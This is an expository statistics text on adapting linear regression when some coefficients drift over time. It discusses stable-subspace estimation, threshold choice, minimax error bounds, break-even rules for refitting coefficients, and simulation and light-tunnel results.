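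$$\hat c_{jk} = \text{corr}\left(Y_k - X_k\bar\gamma_j,\; X_k\bar\gamma_j\right)$$

and counts block j as stable if

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|\hat c_{jk}| \le \lambda,$$

where λ is a small threshold between 0 and 1.

In the example with the turned axes, the drifting coordinate fell from 3 to 1, so its average is 2. A prediction based on 2 is too weak at the start, so part of the signal stays in the error. If both axes and the noise have variance 0.5, the correlation is 0.41 at the start, falls to zero halfway through the history and reaches −0.41 at the end. These values would cancel in a plain average, but the average of their absolute values is 0.21. The true correlation along the stable axis is zero throughout.

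The threshold must be above zero because sample correlations are never exactly zero. Even for a stable block, their average absolute value is about $0.8/\sqrt{w}$, or 0.07 for windows of 125 observations. In the example, a λ of 0.1 or 0.15 would separate the two axes.

In blocks with more than one dimension, the test can miss a change in the coefficients, because the change produces no correlation if its effect on the outcome is uncorrelated with the average prediction. Lazzaretto and colleagues assume this does not happen. Where that assumption is doubtful, they suggest checking the projected coefficients directly, for example by their variance across windows.

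Once the blocks have their labels, the analyst returns to the whole history and runs the pooled regression for $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ with the estimated axes in place of the true ones. If the columns of $\hat U$ are the axes of the blocks that passed, then

$$\hat\beta_{\text{inv}} = \hat U(\hat U^\top X^\top X \hat U)^{-1}\hat U^\top X^\top Y.$$

The windows only determine the axes and the labels.

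### Choosing the threshold

Lazzaretto and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on data left out of the fit. The candidates are zero and the average correlation of each block, so raising λ adds blocks to the stable part one by one, starting with the steadiest. At λ = 0 essentially nothing counts as stable, and the method reduces to a fit on recent data alone.

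They divide the history into ten parts, leave out one at a time, and estimate $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ from the other nine. Within the part left out, they re-estimate the drifting component from 2p consecutive observations, as if these were adaptation data, and predict the next observation. They repeat this along the whole part and average the explained variance over the ten parts. This procedure mimics the actual task, but the resulting λ suits adaptation samples of about 2p observations better than much larger or smaller ones.

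Lazzaretto and colleagues choose the lowest threshold λ whose explained variance is within one standard error of the highest. When two thresholds predict about equally well, they therefore use the one that counts more directions as drifting. They aim not to overestimate the stable part on average, but they concede that overestimation is hard to avoid when the history is short.

### What a wrong label costs

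The letting agency example shows why they prefer to err in this direction. Suppose the agency wrongly treats the price of floor area as drifting. It then estimates two numbers instead of one from the eight new leases, which adds at least an eighth of the noise variance, or about 2,800, to its excess prediction error. With 80 new leases, the increase would be about 280. At worst, the agency treats everything as drifting and gets the same fit as it would from the new data alone.

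If the agency wrongly treats the distance coefficient as stable and keeps it at −40, the excess error is again the old model's 19,200. More history cannot reduce this error, and neither can more new leases, because the agency no longer uses them to estimate this coefficient.

Treating a drifting direction as stable is harmless if the drift is small. If the coefficient had changed by less than about 11 dollars per kilometre, the agency would have done better to keep −40 than to estimate a new value from eight leases. With 80 leases, the break-even point is below 4 dollars per kilometre. Cross-validation on predictions accounts for this trade-off, unlike a significance test for drift.

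### A slightly tilted subspace

Even with correct labels, the estimated axes are never exactly right. In the example with the turned axes, suppose the estimated stable axis is off by an angle θ, so that it has a component along the drifting direction proportional to sin θ. The drifting coordinate averaged 2 in the history and later falls to −1.5, a change of 3.5. If the inputs vary equally along both axes, the coefficient the analyst holds fixed is wrong by 3.5 × sin θ, which is 0.31 for a tilt of five degrees. This is the same kind of bias that a wrong label causes, but much smaller.

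For subspaces with more dimensions, Lazzaretto and colleagues measure the tilt in their 2026 paper by the largest principal angle, the largest angle between any direction in the estimated subspace and the true subspace. Its sine equals the size of the difference between the two projection matrices,

$$\sin\theta_{\max} = \lVert \hat\Pi - \Pi \rVert,$$

where the double bars stand for the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length one. The value is the same for the stable and the drifting subspace.

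For a history of $T_0$ observations, they assume that with high probability

$$\sin\theta_{\max} = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{T_0}}\right).$$

At this rate, halving the tilt takes four times as much historical data, and the number of inputs affects the tilt only through its logarithm. The tilt therefore shrinks toward zero as the historical data grows, unlike the bias from a wrong label.

Lazzaretto and colleagues give reasons for assuming this rate but do not prove it. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the principal axes of a matrix can turn when the matrix contains errors, and the error in estimating a fixed covariance matrix shrinks at about this rate. These standard results do not apply exactly here because the covariance matrix changes over time. In their simulation with seven stable and three drifting directions, and histories of 1,000, 3,500 and 8,000 observations, the error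 fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T_0}$. This supports the assumption for one kind of simulated data. Their analysis also assumes that every direction is labelled correctly.

### What the history must contain

Even in a long history, the inputs must have varied in every direction. An agency that has only let flats in the centre cannot estimate the effect of distance, let alone judge whether it is stable. The 2026 paper formally requires a minimum amount of variation along every direction in the historical data.

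The covariances of the inputs must also identify the axes. For right-angled axes, distinct variances in a single period are enough in principle, but if two of them are nearly equal, a little noise turns the axes a long way. For oblique axes with all blocks of size one, a uniqueness theorem that Cai and Li use implies that the ratio of the variances along any two axes must change at some point. For example, the agency could replace floor area with excess area, which is uncorrelated with distance. But if the spreads of excess area and distance always rose and fell in proportion, many other pairs of axes would also be uncorrelated in every window, and the covariances could not identify the right pair.

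Finally, the coefficients must already have moved in every direction in which they will move later. A direction that has not yet drifted passes the constancy test, however long the record. The test can also miss a very recent change. If a coefficient changed only in the last of 25 windows, and the correlation there is 0.4, the average over all windows rises by less than 0.02, which is hard to tell from chance. Recent changes matter most for the next prediction, so it makes sense to check the latest windows separately as well.

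### Searching for a stable subspace by optimization

The windows require outcomes from many past periods. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, need labelled data from only one old environment, together with inputs from the new environment whose outcomes are still unknown. They make up for the missing outcomes with a stronger assumption about why the relation changes:

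$$Y = X^\top\beta^* + E^\top h + U, \qquad X = \Theta Z + \Delta E + W.$$

Here E is a set of hidden influences on both the inputs and the outcome, and only its distribution differs between the environments. Z is another hidden source of variation, and U and W are noise. The matrices Θ and Δ determine which directions of the inputs vary with Z and with E.

The effect of the inputs, $\beta^*$, never changes. But a regression cannot include E, so the inputs that respond to E act as partial proxies for it, and how well they do so depends on how much E varies. When E starts to vary more, the best coefficients change only along the directions in Δ, and the covariance matrix of the inputs changes along the same directions. In this model, the inputs therefore show where the relation has drifted, although in general they cannot. If the directions in Θ are at right angles to those in Δ, the best predictor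 that uses only the directions in Θ is the same in both environments.

To find such directions, Dharmakeerthi and colleagues minimise

$$\text{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(Y - X^\top V\alpha)^2\big] + \upsilon\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert V^\top(\Sigma_{\text{new}} - \Sigma_{\text{old}})V\big\rVert^2.$$

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and α contains the coefficients within it. The first term of the objective is the prediction error in the old environment, the second keeps the coefficients small, and the third penalises directions along which the variances or covariances of the inputs have changed. For a given V, the best α has a simple formula. The algorithm improves V by repeatedly taking a step that lowers the objective and then making the columns perpendicular again.

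Such a search can end in a local optimum, but Dharmakeerthi and colleagues prove that this does little harm if η is large. They assume, mainly to simplify the presentation, that the inputs vary more in the new environment than in the old one. Then, at almost every point where the search can stop, the cosine of the angle between the chosen subspace and the affected directions is at most a constant times $(\upsilon\eta^2)^{-1/6}$. As η grows, this bound falls towards zero, the cosine of a right angle, but halving it takes an eightfold increase in η.

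A larger η also raises the error in the old environment, because the predictor loses useful directions, but it tends to shrink the gap between the errors in the two environments. The error in the new environment is the sum of the old environment's error and this gap, so it often falls at first and then rises as η increases.

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which a predictor that uses only the stable directions beats the old model in the new environment. If the stable and affected directions are at right angles and together fill the space, the new coefficients in the affected directions must be closer to zero than to their old values, with closeness measured by the effect on predictions. The same condition applies to the letting agency before it has any new leases. The distance coefficient went from −40 to −10, so ignoring distance (measured from the pivot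 at eight kilometres) would have been better than keeping the old value. Keeping the old value would have been better if the coefficient had only gone to −25.

However, the agency could not have used this method to find the drift, because the price of distance can change while the mix of flats on offer stays the same. The third term is then zero for every subspace, and nothing steers the search away from distance. The method also helps little if the variances of the inputs rise equally in all directions, since the penalty is then the same for every subspace. The method of Lazzaretto and colleagues can handle both cases if there are outcomes from enough past periods to detect changes in the coefficients.

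In one test, Dharmakeerthi and colleagues predicted the economic output of historically urban European regions from data on rural ones. They used labels for about a fifth of the urban data to choose the settings. Larger values of η improved the predictions. When they restricted the subspace to a single direction, that direction depended mostly on the quality of historical institutions. This fits earlier economic research, which had treated institutions as independent of urbanization.

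In three other tests, they had no labels for tuning and relied on rules of thumb, such as keeping enough dimensions to explain 90% of the input variance. They predicted summer forest fires from the rest of the year, autumn bike rentals from spring, and the quality of red wine from that of white. With the settings these rules gave, the method beat the old model in all three tests. Every setting they tried beat the old model on the wines, but some did worse than it on the fires and the bikes. They call for more systematic ways to choose the settings.

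## Re-estimating the drifting part and comparing with a fit on new data alone

The analyst uses the historical data to estimate the stable component and a set of q drifting directions. The m new cases are then used to estimate q numbers instead of p.

### The adaptation step

Lazzaretto and colleagues subtract the stable prediction from each new outcome, regress what remains on the drifting directions, and add the two parts. Let the columns of $\hat U_{\text{res}}$ be the drifting directions, and let $X_{\text{ad}}$ and $Y_{\text{ad}}$ contain the inputs and outcomes of the adaptation data. The estimate of the drifting component is

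$$\hat\delta = \hat U_{\text{res}}\left(\hat U_{\text{res}}^\top X_{\text{ad}}^\top X_{\text{ad}}\hat U_{\text{res}}\right)^{-1}\hat U_{\text{res}}^\top X_{\text{ad}}^\top\left(Y_{\text{ad}} - X_{\text{ad}}\hat\beta_{\text{inv}}\right),$$

and the adapted model is

$$\hat\gamma = \hat\beta_{\text{inv}} + \hat\delta.$$

In the example with the turned axes, a single new case gives a rough estimate of the drifting coordinate. The stable component is (1, 1.73) and the drifting direction is (0.866, −0.5). Suppose the drifting coordinate has fallen to −1.5, so the true coefficients are now (−0.30, 2.48). The new case has inputs (2, 1) and outcome 2.2, of which 0.32 is noise. The stable prediction is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1.73 = 3.73, leaving a remainder of −1.53. The projection of the inputs onto the drifting direction is 2 × 0.866 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.23. Dividing −1.53 by 1.23 gives an estimated coordinate of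 −1.24, and the adapted coefficients are (−0.08, 2.35).

Both coefficients are now fairly close to their true values. A regression of the outcome on both inputs could not determine the coefficients from this one case alone, because every pair (a, b) with 2a + b = 2.2 fits it perfectly.

The same thing happens with more inputs. Least squares on all p inputs has to invert the p × p matrix $X_{\text{ad}}^\top X_{\text{ad}}$, whose rank is at most m, so it has no inverse when there are fewer than p cases. The matrix in the adaptation step is only q × q, so q cases are enough if their inputs vary along all the drifting directions, though in practice the analyst wants more. Lazzaretto and colleagues count it as a separate benefit that the method can be used when the number of cases is between q and p, where ordinary least squares is not feasible.

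The step also needs the drifting coefficients to stay roughly constant from the first adaptation case to the case the analyst wants to predict.

### The least error that new data alone can guarantee

To judge the divided fit, we need to know how well a method could do without the history. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, answers this for methods that know nothing about the coefficients in advance. For each method, consider the coefficients for which its average excess prediction error is largest. The minimax risk is the lowest value that any method can achieve for this worst case. If the linear model is correct and the m cases always determine a unique fit, ordinary least squares achieves the minimax risk exactly, whatever the distribution of the inputs. With noise variance σ², the risk is

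$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\text{E}\left[\text{tr}\left(\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\right)\right],$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the sample covariance matrix of the inputs, rescaled so that its average is the identity matrix.

If $\tilde\Sigma$ always equalled its average, the trace would be p and the risk would be σ²p/m. In a real sample the variances fluctuate, and one below the average raises the risk more than one equally far above lowers it. For a single input, sample variances of 0.5 and 1.5 times the true value have inverses of 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 instead of 1. So σ²p/m is a lower bound on the worst-case error of every method that uses only the new data.

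For small samples this bound is too generous. Mourtada derives a sharper one from leverage, which is the amount by which the fitted value of a case rises when its own outcome rises by one. The minimax risk equals σ² times the average of ℓ/(1−ℓ), where ℓ is the leverage of one case among m + 1. The leverages in a regression add up to the number of coefficients, so their average is p/(m+1). Unevenness in the leverages can only raise the average of ℓ/(1−ℓ), which gives

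$$\text{risk} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2 p}{m-p+1}.$$

For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, the exact value is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{m-p-1}.$$

The two expressions are nearly the same unless m is close to p, so Gaussian inputs are almost the easiest case for least squares. Other inputs can be much harder.

With fewer than p cases the minimax risk is infinite, because the inputs of the new cases do not span every direction and the coefficient along a missing direction could be anything. The same can happen with more than p cases if some inputs are indicators. If one flat in ten has a roof terrace, there is a 43% chance that none of the agency's eight new leases includes one, in which case those leases contain no information about what a terrace is worth. The divided fit avoids this problem if the value of a terrace belongs to the stable part.

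A method with prior knowledge can beat the bound. Mourtada's example is ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients towards zero and is optimal if they come from a Gaussian distribution centred at zero. The divided fit uses a different kind of prior knowledge, an estimate of the stable component. But if the drifting component can take any value, the same result applies to the regression on the q drifting directions, and no method can guarantee an error below σ²q/m.

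### The guarantee for the divided fit

Because the projections of the inputs onto the two subspaces are uncorrelated, the excess prediction error is the sum of one term for each component. The stable component has p − q coefficients, estimated from n historical cases, and the drifting component has q coefficients, estimated from m new ones. The total should therefore be of the order

$$\frac{p-q}{n} + \frac{q}{m}.$$

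Theorem 3 of Lazzaretto and colleagues turns this into a guarantee. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{old}}$ be an upper limit on the noise variance in the history and $\sigma^2_{\text{new}}$ the noise variance in the new period. Then there are constants $C_{\text{inv}}$ and $C_{\text{res}}$ such that

$$\text{error}_{\text{divided}} \;\le\; \sigma^2_{\text{old}}\,\frac{p-q}{n}\,C_{\text{inv}} + \sigma^2_{\text{new}}\,\frac{q}{m}\,C_{\text{res}},$$

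and the advantage over least squares on the new data is

$$\text{error}_{\text{new only}} - \text{error}_{\text{divided}} \;\ge\; \sigma^2_{\text{new}}\,\frac{p-q}{m} - \sigma^2_{\text{old}}\,\frac{p-q}{n}\,C_{\text{inv}}.$$

The theorem's most important assumption is that the analyst knows both subspaces exactly. It therefore does not account for tilted axes and wrong labels, which are the method's main practical difficulty. It also assumes that the division persists into the new period, that the coefficients and variances stay constant within that period, and that n and m are both at least p. The method can run on samples smaller than p, but the guarantee does not cover them.

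The factor p − q appears in both terms of the second inequality. It affects the size of the advantage but not its sign, which is positive whenever

$$n > m\,C_{\text{inv}}\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{new}}}.$$

With equal noise in both periods, this only requires the history to be more than $C_{\text{inv}}$ times as long as the adaptation data. The factor $C_{\text{inv}}$ is close to 1 if the history is long and the inputs varied as much along the stable directions then as they do now. If their variance was only half as large, the factor is about 2. For example, an agency that used to let flats of nearly equal size has a less precise estimate of the price per square metre, and the imprecision matters more once it lets flats of all sizes.

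The theorem also requires the smallest eigenvalue of $X_{\text{ad}}^\top X_{\text{ad}}/m$ to stay above some fixed positive number with certainty, so that every sample of new inputs varies by a minimum amount in every direction. Mourtada proves that this is impossible for independent draws from any one distribution with two or more inputs. The probability that the eigenvalue falls below a small number t is at least $(ct)^{m/2}$ for a constant c (after rescaling the inputs), which is tiny but never zero. Read literally, the first inequality therefore does not apply to randomly sampled cases. The flaw is more in the theorem's statement than in the method, because the exact error formulas for Gaussian inputs need no such condition, and Mourtada obtains bounds of order σ²p/m for any inputs that rarely fall very close to a fixed hyperplane.

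### Errors with ten inputs

Lazzaretto and colleagues simulate data with ten inputs, a noise variance of 0.64 and up to 6,000 historical cases. Seven directions in the input space are stable and three drift. If the inputs are Gaussian and the analyst knows the stable part, the exact excess error with m new cases is 6.4/(m − 11) for the fit on new data alone and 1.92/(m − 4) for the divided fit, which re-estimates only the three drifting directions.

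| New cases (m) | New-data-only fit | Divided fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no unique fit | 0.48 | |
| 15 | 1.60 | 0.17 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With m = 15 new cases, the new-data-only fit has nine times the error of the divided fit. As m grows, this ratio falls towards 10/3, the ratio of their numbers of coefficients. The absolute difference in error shrinks much faster, and at m = 100 it is only 8% of the irreducible noise variance.

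In the smallest samples, the new-data-only fit can be worse than using no new outcomes. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 along each axis and the three drifting coefficients are now −0.5. Zero-shot prediction with the stable component ignores these coefficients, giving an error of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The new-data-only fit has more than twice that error at m = 15 and about the same error at m = 20.

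The results in the table also depend on subtracting the stable prediction. In the whole population, the subtraction makes no difference to the drifting coefficients, because the two projections are uncorrelated. In 20 cases, however, their sample correlation is typically about 0.2 in either direction, and skipping the subtraction leaves the stable part of the outcome as additional noise. With seven stable coefficients of 0.2, as in the simulations, and inputs of variance 1, that part has a variance of 7 × 0.04 = 0.28. Without the subtraction, the error of the divided fit at m = 20 would rise from 0.12 to 3 × (0.64 + 0.28)/16 = 0.17. If the stable part had a variance of 5, the error would rise to 1.06, and the new-data-only fit would be better.

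### The noise that past drift adds

The table treats the stable component as known, but the analyst has to estimate it with a pooled regression on the history. The drifting term $X_t^\top\delta_t$ acts as additional noise in that regression, but in the proof of Theorem 3, Lazzaretto and colleagues count only $\varepsilon_t$ when they compute the variance of $\hat\beta_{\text{inv}}$ for given inputs. The constant in the first term of their bound is therefore too small whenever the drifting part affects the outcome.

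The omission does not change the rate. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Lazzaretto and colleagues include the missing term, again with known subspaces. Each historical case contributes the product of its stable projection and its drifting term. These products have mean zero because the projections are uncorrelated, and they are bounded if the inputs and coefficients are bounded. A concentration inequality then shows that the sum of n products grows only like $\sqrt n$. The regression divides this sum by a quantity that grows like n, so the resulting coefficient error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and its square like 1/n, as for ordinary noise.

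For Gaussian inputs, the correction amounts to replacing σ² with σ² + τ², where τ² is the average variance of the drifting term over the history. In the simulations the two components explain about equal shares of the outcome, so take τ² = 0.28 as well. With 6,000 historical cases, the error from the stable component is then

$$\frac{7\times(0.64+0.28)}{6000} \approx 0.0011,$$

compared with 0.0007 if one counts only $\varepsilon_t$. Either figure is less than 1% of the 0.12 that the adaptation step contributes at m = 20. The missing term matters more when the history is short or the past drift was violent. With τ² = 10 the error from the stable component would be 0.012, a tenth of the adaptation error.

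An error in $\hat\beta_{\text{inv}}$ also affects the second step, because the analyst then subtracts a slightly wrong prediction from the new outcomes. The 2026 paper tracks this effect too. With known subspaces it mostly averages out, since the projections are uncorrelated in the new data as well. In the Gaussian example it is the same as raising the noise variance from 0.640 to 0.641, which changes the adaptation error only in the fourth decimal. (Errors in the estimated subspaces leave more behind.)

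The 2025 proof overstates the error in the drifting part. It uses the inverse of the full p × p matrix, which gives the variance that the drifting coefficients would have in a regression on all ten inputs. At m = 20 that is 3 × 0.64/9 = 0.21, but the actual adaptation step estimates only three coefficients and has an error of 0.12. The advantage in the theorem therefore comes only from not estimating the other seven coefficients from new data, which reduces the error by 0.50 here before adding back the small error from the history. The theorem leaves out a further reduction of 0.09, which comes from estimating the three drifting coefficients more precisely when the other seven are held fixed.

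### When to keep a coefficient that has changed

As the rent example showed, keeping a slightly outdated coefficient can be better than re-estimating it from a few cases. A simple rule gives the point at which the two options do equally well.

Consider one direction along which the input has variance v, uncorrelated with the others. If its coefficient has changed by d and the analyst freezes it at the old value, each prediction is off by d times the input, and the excess error is

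$$v\,d^2.$$

If the analyst refits the coefficient on m new cases, the estimate has a variance of about σ²/(mv). Multiplying by v gives its effect on predictions, about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

The variance of the input cancels, so every refitted direction costs about the same. Freezing is better as long as

$$m < \frac{\sigma^2}{v\,d^2}.$$

With d = 0.2, v = 1 and σ² = 0.64, freezing is better when there are fewer than 16 new cases. In general, it is better when the change is smaller than one standard error of the new estimate.

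The letting agency's distance coefficient changed by 30 dollars per kilometre. With a noise variance of 22,500 and a variance of 21.3 for the distances, the break-even point is 22,500/(21.3 × 900), or about 1.2 leases, so the agency should re-estimate this coefficient almost at once. If the price of a square metre had also fallen, from 15 dollars to 14, and floor areas had a standard deviation of 20 square metres, the break-even point for that coefficient would be 22,500/400, or about 56 leases. With eight leases, the agency should keep the old value of 15 dollars.

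The rule slightly underestimates the sample size up to which freezing is better, because σ²/m is too low for small samples. If a fourth coefficient has changed by 0.2 in the Gaussian example with three drifting directions, refitting all four gives a total error of 4 × 0.64/(m − 5). Freezing the fourth gives 0.04 for that coefficient plus 3 × 0.68/(m − 4) for the other three, whose noise variance rises by 0.04. The two totals are equal at m = 21, while the rule gives m = 16.

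A harder problem is that the analyst does not know d. The new cases provide little help when the decision is close, because the change is then only one standard error. A significance test at the 5% level would detect such a change about 17% of the time. The test also typically keeps the old value until the change is about two standard errors, although refitting is already better beyond one.

If a coefficient has fluctuated around a steady average with variance s², and will go on doing so, freezing it at that average adds v·s² to the expected loss. The analyst can then use s², estimated from the history, in place of d² in the rule. This works only for directions that have already moved. Instead of freezing or fully refitting the coefficient, the analyst can also move it part of the way towards its new estimate.

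### When the new-data-only fit overtakes

The break-even rule extends to the whole model. By freezing p − q coefficients, the analyst saves about σ²(p − q)/m in variance. The price is the total error of the frozen coefficients, B, which is the sum of v·d² over all of them plus the small error from estimating them on the history. The new-data-only fit becomes better at about

$$m = \frac{(p-q)\,\sigma^2}{B}.$$

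The table applies this to the model with seven frozen coefficients, inputs of variance 1 and 6,000 historical cases. The last column uses the Gaussian formulas.

| Change in the frozen coefficients | B | Break-even m by the rule | Break-even m, Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | about 4,200 | about 4,200 |
| One changed by 0.2 | 0.04 | 112 | 123 |
| All seven changed by 0.2 | 0.28 | 16 | 27 |
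| One changed by 1 | 1 | 4 | between 15 and 16 |

If nothing has changed, the fit on new data alone needs about 4,200 cases to catch up. Lazzaretto and colleagues estimate the stable component from the history alone because they have in mind a history much longer than the adaptation data. In that case, adding the new cases would improve accuracy little and take more computing time. An analyst with thousands of new cases could add them to the pooled regression.

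A small change in one coefficient lowers the crossing point to 123, and one large change lowers it to about 16. In the last row the rule gives 4, fewer than the ten cases least squares needs to run, so the new-data-only fit does better almost as soon as it can be run. Seven small changes add less error than one large one, because the added error grows with the square of each change.

The analyst can move gradually from the divided fit to the new-data-only fit. Under the break-even rule, the analyst refits more directions as m grows, starting with those that have changed most relative to the noise. The two fits are identical once the analyst refits every direction.

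### When the coefficients keep moving

All these comparisons assume that the coefficients stay constant throughout the new period, so that more adaptation data always help. If the drifting coefficients keep changing, older adaptation cases become misleading too, and the analyst has to limit how far back the adaptation data go.

Suppose each of the q drifting coefficients moves steadily by g per case, and the inputs along them have variance v. An estimate from the latest m cases lags behind by about m/2 cases, so its error for each coefficient is about σ²/m + v·g²m²/4. This is smallest when

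$$m^3 = \frac{2\sigma^2}{v\,g^2}.$$

The new-data-only fit has the same lag in q coefficients as the divided fit but has variance from all p, so its best window is longer by a factor of $(p/q)^{1/3}$. With g = 0.01 and the values used above, the best window is 23 cases for the divided fit, with an error of about 0.12, and 35 cases for the new-data-only fit, with an error of about 0.27. The second error is more than twice the first because the new-data-only fit has to include more outdated cases to limit the variance of its seven unnecessary estimates. The approximation understates the new-data-only fit's error at these sample sizes.

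## Results in simulations, on a physical device and in sequential decisions

The error formulas for the divided fit assume that the analyst knows which directions are stable. With real data the analyst has to estimate them, and how much of the advantage then remains can only be measured by experiment. Lazzaretto and colleagues tested the method in simulations, where they knew the true division, and once on measurements from an optical device. Later work extends the method to an agent that chooses actions.

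### Recovering the stable component

The main simulations use the ten-input setting introduced earlier, with seven stable directions and a noise variance of 0.64. A random rotation mixes the directions, so in general every input's coefficient drifts. The covariance matrix of the inputs has four blocks, and its entries change ten times during the history. Along the unrotated axes, the stable coefficients are all 0.2 and the drifting ones move between −0.25 and 1.

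Lazzaretto and colleagues varied the size of the history from 500 to 6,000 observations, with 20 repetitions at each size. They measured the squared error of the estimated stable component divided by the squared length of the true one, so an estimate of zero would have an error of 1. The error fell towards zero as the history grew.

They conclude that the method needs a long history, because noise can disrupt both the search for the blocks and the choice of which blocks are stable. With 500 observations, each window contains about 62 cases to estimate a covariance matrix with 55 distinct entries. Lazzaretto's doctoral thesis, *Exploiting invariance to learn under distribution shifts* (2026), also notes that the method depends on these covariance estimates and suggests looking for more robust ways to find the subspaces.

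The error also fell towards zero in the version with rapid drift. In that version, Lazzaretto and colleagues redrew each drifting coefficient at every time point from an interval of width 1 whose centre jumped 20 times during the history.

### Zero-shot prediction after a reversal

The simulation tested prediction without new outcomes by setting the three drifting coefficients to −1, far outside the historical range, for 250 further observations. With a long enough history, the estimated stable component still had a positive R². Pooled least squares and the maximin effect both had a negative R², meaning they predicted worse than a constant.

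A rough calculation shows the sizes involved. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 and the pooled fit has a coefficient of 0.3 along each drifting direction. In the test period the outcome has a variance of 0.28 + 3 + 0.64 = 3.92, of which the stable component explains 0.28, or 7%. The pooled fit explains

$$0.28 - 3\times(2\times0.3 + 0.3^2) = -1.79,$$

which is an R² of −0.46. If the drifting coefficients had stayed at 0.3, the pooled fit would have explained 0.55, twice as much as the stable component. The simulation therefore confirms the worst-case guarantee under a shift that reverses most of the drifting effects, which is when ignoring them helps most. It does not tell an analyst how likely such a reversal is.

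### Adapting with 15 to 100 new cases

For the adaptation step, Lazzaretto and colleagues fixed the history at 6,000 observations, then set the drifting coefficients to −0.5 for 1,000 observations and to −2 for another 1,000. At each step they re-estimated the drifting component from the latest m observations and computed the expected error for the next one. They used m = 15, 20, 50 and 100, or 1.5, 2, 5 and 10 times the number of inputs.

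The divided fit had a smaller error than the new-data-only fit with 15 and 20 new cases, but the two became comparable as the number of new cases grew. When Lazzaretto and colleagues supplied the true stable component, the divided fit had the smaller error at every sample size.

The reason for the difference is that more new cases cannot correct an error in the part of the model that the analyst holds fixed. Suppose the drifting coefficients averaged 0.3 in the history and are now −2, and the inputs have variance 1. If the estimated stable subspace is tilted by an angle θ towards the direction of this change, the extra error is about

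$$3\times2.3^2\times\sin^2\theta = 15.9\,\sin^2\theta.$$

The table compares this with the advantage that the Gaussian formulas give for a perfectly known division.

| New cases (m) | Advantage with the true division | Tilt that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.43 | 17° |
| 20 | 0.59 | 11° |
| 50 | 0.12 | 5° |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3° |

Even a crude estimate of the subspace is good enough with 15 new cases, but with 100, an estimate that is tilted by three degrees can remove the whole benefit.

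In an appendix, Lazzaretto and colleagues compare the simulated errors with their theoretical bounds, but they seem to have swapped the numbers of stable and drifting directions. They plot the advantage against σ²/m times three, the number of drifting directions, which falls from 0.13 at m = 15 to 0.02 at m = 100. The bound multiplies σ²/m by seven, the number of stable directions, which gives 0.30 and 0.04. Their conclusion still holds after the correction, because the exact advantage for Gaussian inputs is larger than the bound at both sample sizes.

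Another simulation tested the predictors through three successive shifts, with drifting coefficients of −0.3, −0.65 and −1 for 150 observations each and adaptation windows of 30 cases. Averaged over 20 runs, the divided fit explained more variance than the new-data-only fit, and more than the stable component or the maximin effect without adaptation. For inputs of variance 1, the true coefficients would explain a total of about 810 over the 450 predictions. According to the Gaussian formulas, estimation error reduces this total by about 33 for the divided fit and about 150 for the new-data-only fit, ignoring the windows that straddle a shift.

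### The light tunnel

The test on real measurements uses a light tunnel, a computer-controlled box built to check statistical methods on a system with known physics. According to *The Causal Chambers* (2024), the tunnel has a light source at one end and two polarizers on rotating frames, and the angle between them determines how much light passes through. Sensors measure the light before, between and after the polarizers.

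Lazzaretto and colleagues predicted the infrared reading at the far end from the brightness of three lights. The main source shines through the polarizers, so its effect on the reading is proportional to cos²θ, where θ is the angle between them. The other two lights are small LEDs behind the polarizers, so their effect does not depend on θ. They treated θ as unknown. A linear model of the reading therefore has one coefficient that drifts as θ changes and two that stay constant.

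The first 7,000 of the 8,000 observations were the history, and the last 1,000 were the test data. During the history, cos²θ varied over most of the range from 0 to 1. In the test period it was around 0.05, because the polarizers were almost crossed and blocked most of the main source's light. The table gives each predictor's R² when it uses no outcomes from the test period.

| Predictor | Historical data | Test data |
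|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.558 | −10.703 |
| Maximin effect | 0.477 | −2.194 |
| Stable component | 0.019 | 0.062 |

The ranking of the methods on the test data is the reverse of their ranking on the historical data. Pooled least squares had estimated a strong effect of the main source, but that effect then almost vanished. The standard deviation of the method's errors was 3.4 times that of the readings. The maximin effect is a more cautious estimate, but it still did worse than a constant prediction, so its coefficient for the main source must still have been more than twice the new value.

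The stable component avoided this failure, but it was hardly better than a constant. Its R² of 0.062 means that it reduced the standard deviation of the errors by about 3%. It explained even less of the variation in the historical data, because most of that variation came from the main source, which this component omits.

The estimated stable subspace had only one dimension, although the physics suggests two. Its direction weights the first LED by 0.96, the second by 0.25 and the main source by 0.14 (ignoring the common sign). The first LED had almost no correlation with the main source, but the second had a correlation of −0.107 with it because of how the data were collected. Lazzaretto and colleagues attribute the missing dimension to this second correlation. The right-angled division requires uncorrelated projections, so even a weak correlation could make the method miss a stable direction.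 An oblique division could in principle recover it if the relation between the main source and the second LED stayed the same.

With adaptation windows of eight cases, the divided fit explained the most variance in the test period, but only slightly more than the new-data-only fit. A small gain would be expected with a single stable direction, because the divided fit still estimates two coefficients instead of three. If the inputs were Gaussian, and ignoring the constant, the error would be 0.40 times the noise variance for the divided fit and 0.75 times for the new-data-only fit. The difference is about a third of the noise variance, compared with more than twice the noise variance in the ten-input simulation with m = 15.

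This test is weak evidence that the method is useful elsewhere. Lazzaretto and colleagues call it a toy example, and they chose a device in which the laws of optics guarantee a stable part. The 1,000 test observations are consecutive and all come from a period with nearly crossed polarizers, so they amount to roughly one test of how well a predictor survives a shift. The outcome also depends on which way the polarizers turned. If they had ended up parallel, a pooled coefficient of half the new value would still have explained three quarters of the main source's contribution, and the pooled fit would probably have performed best by a wide margin.

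### Choosing actions after the rewards have changed

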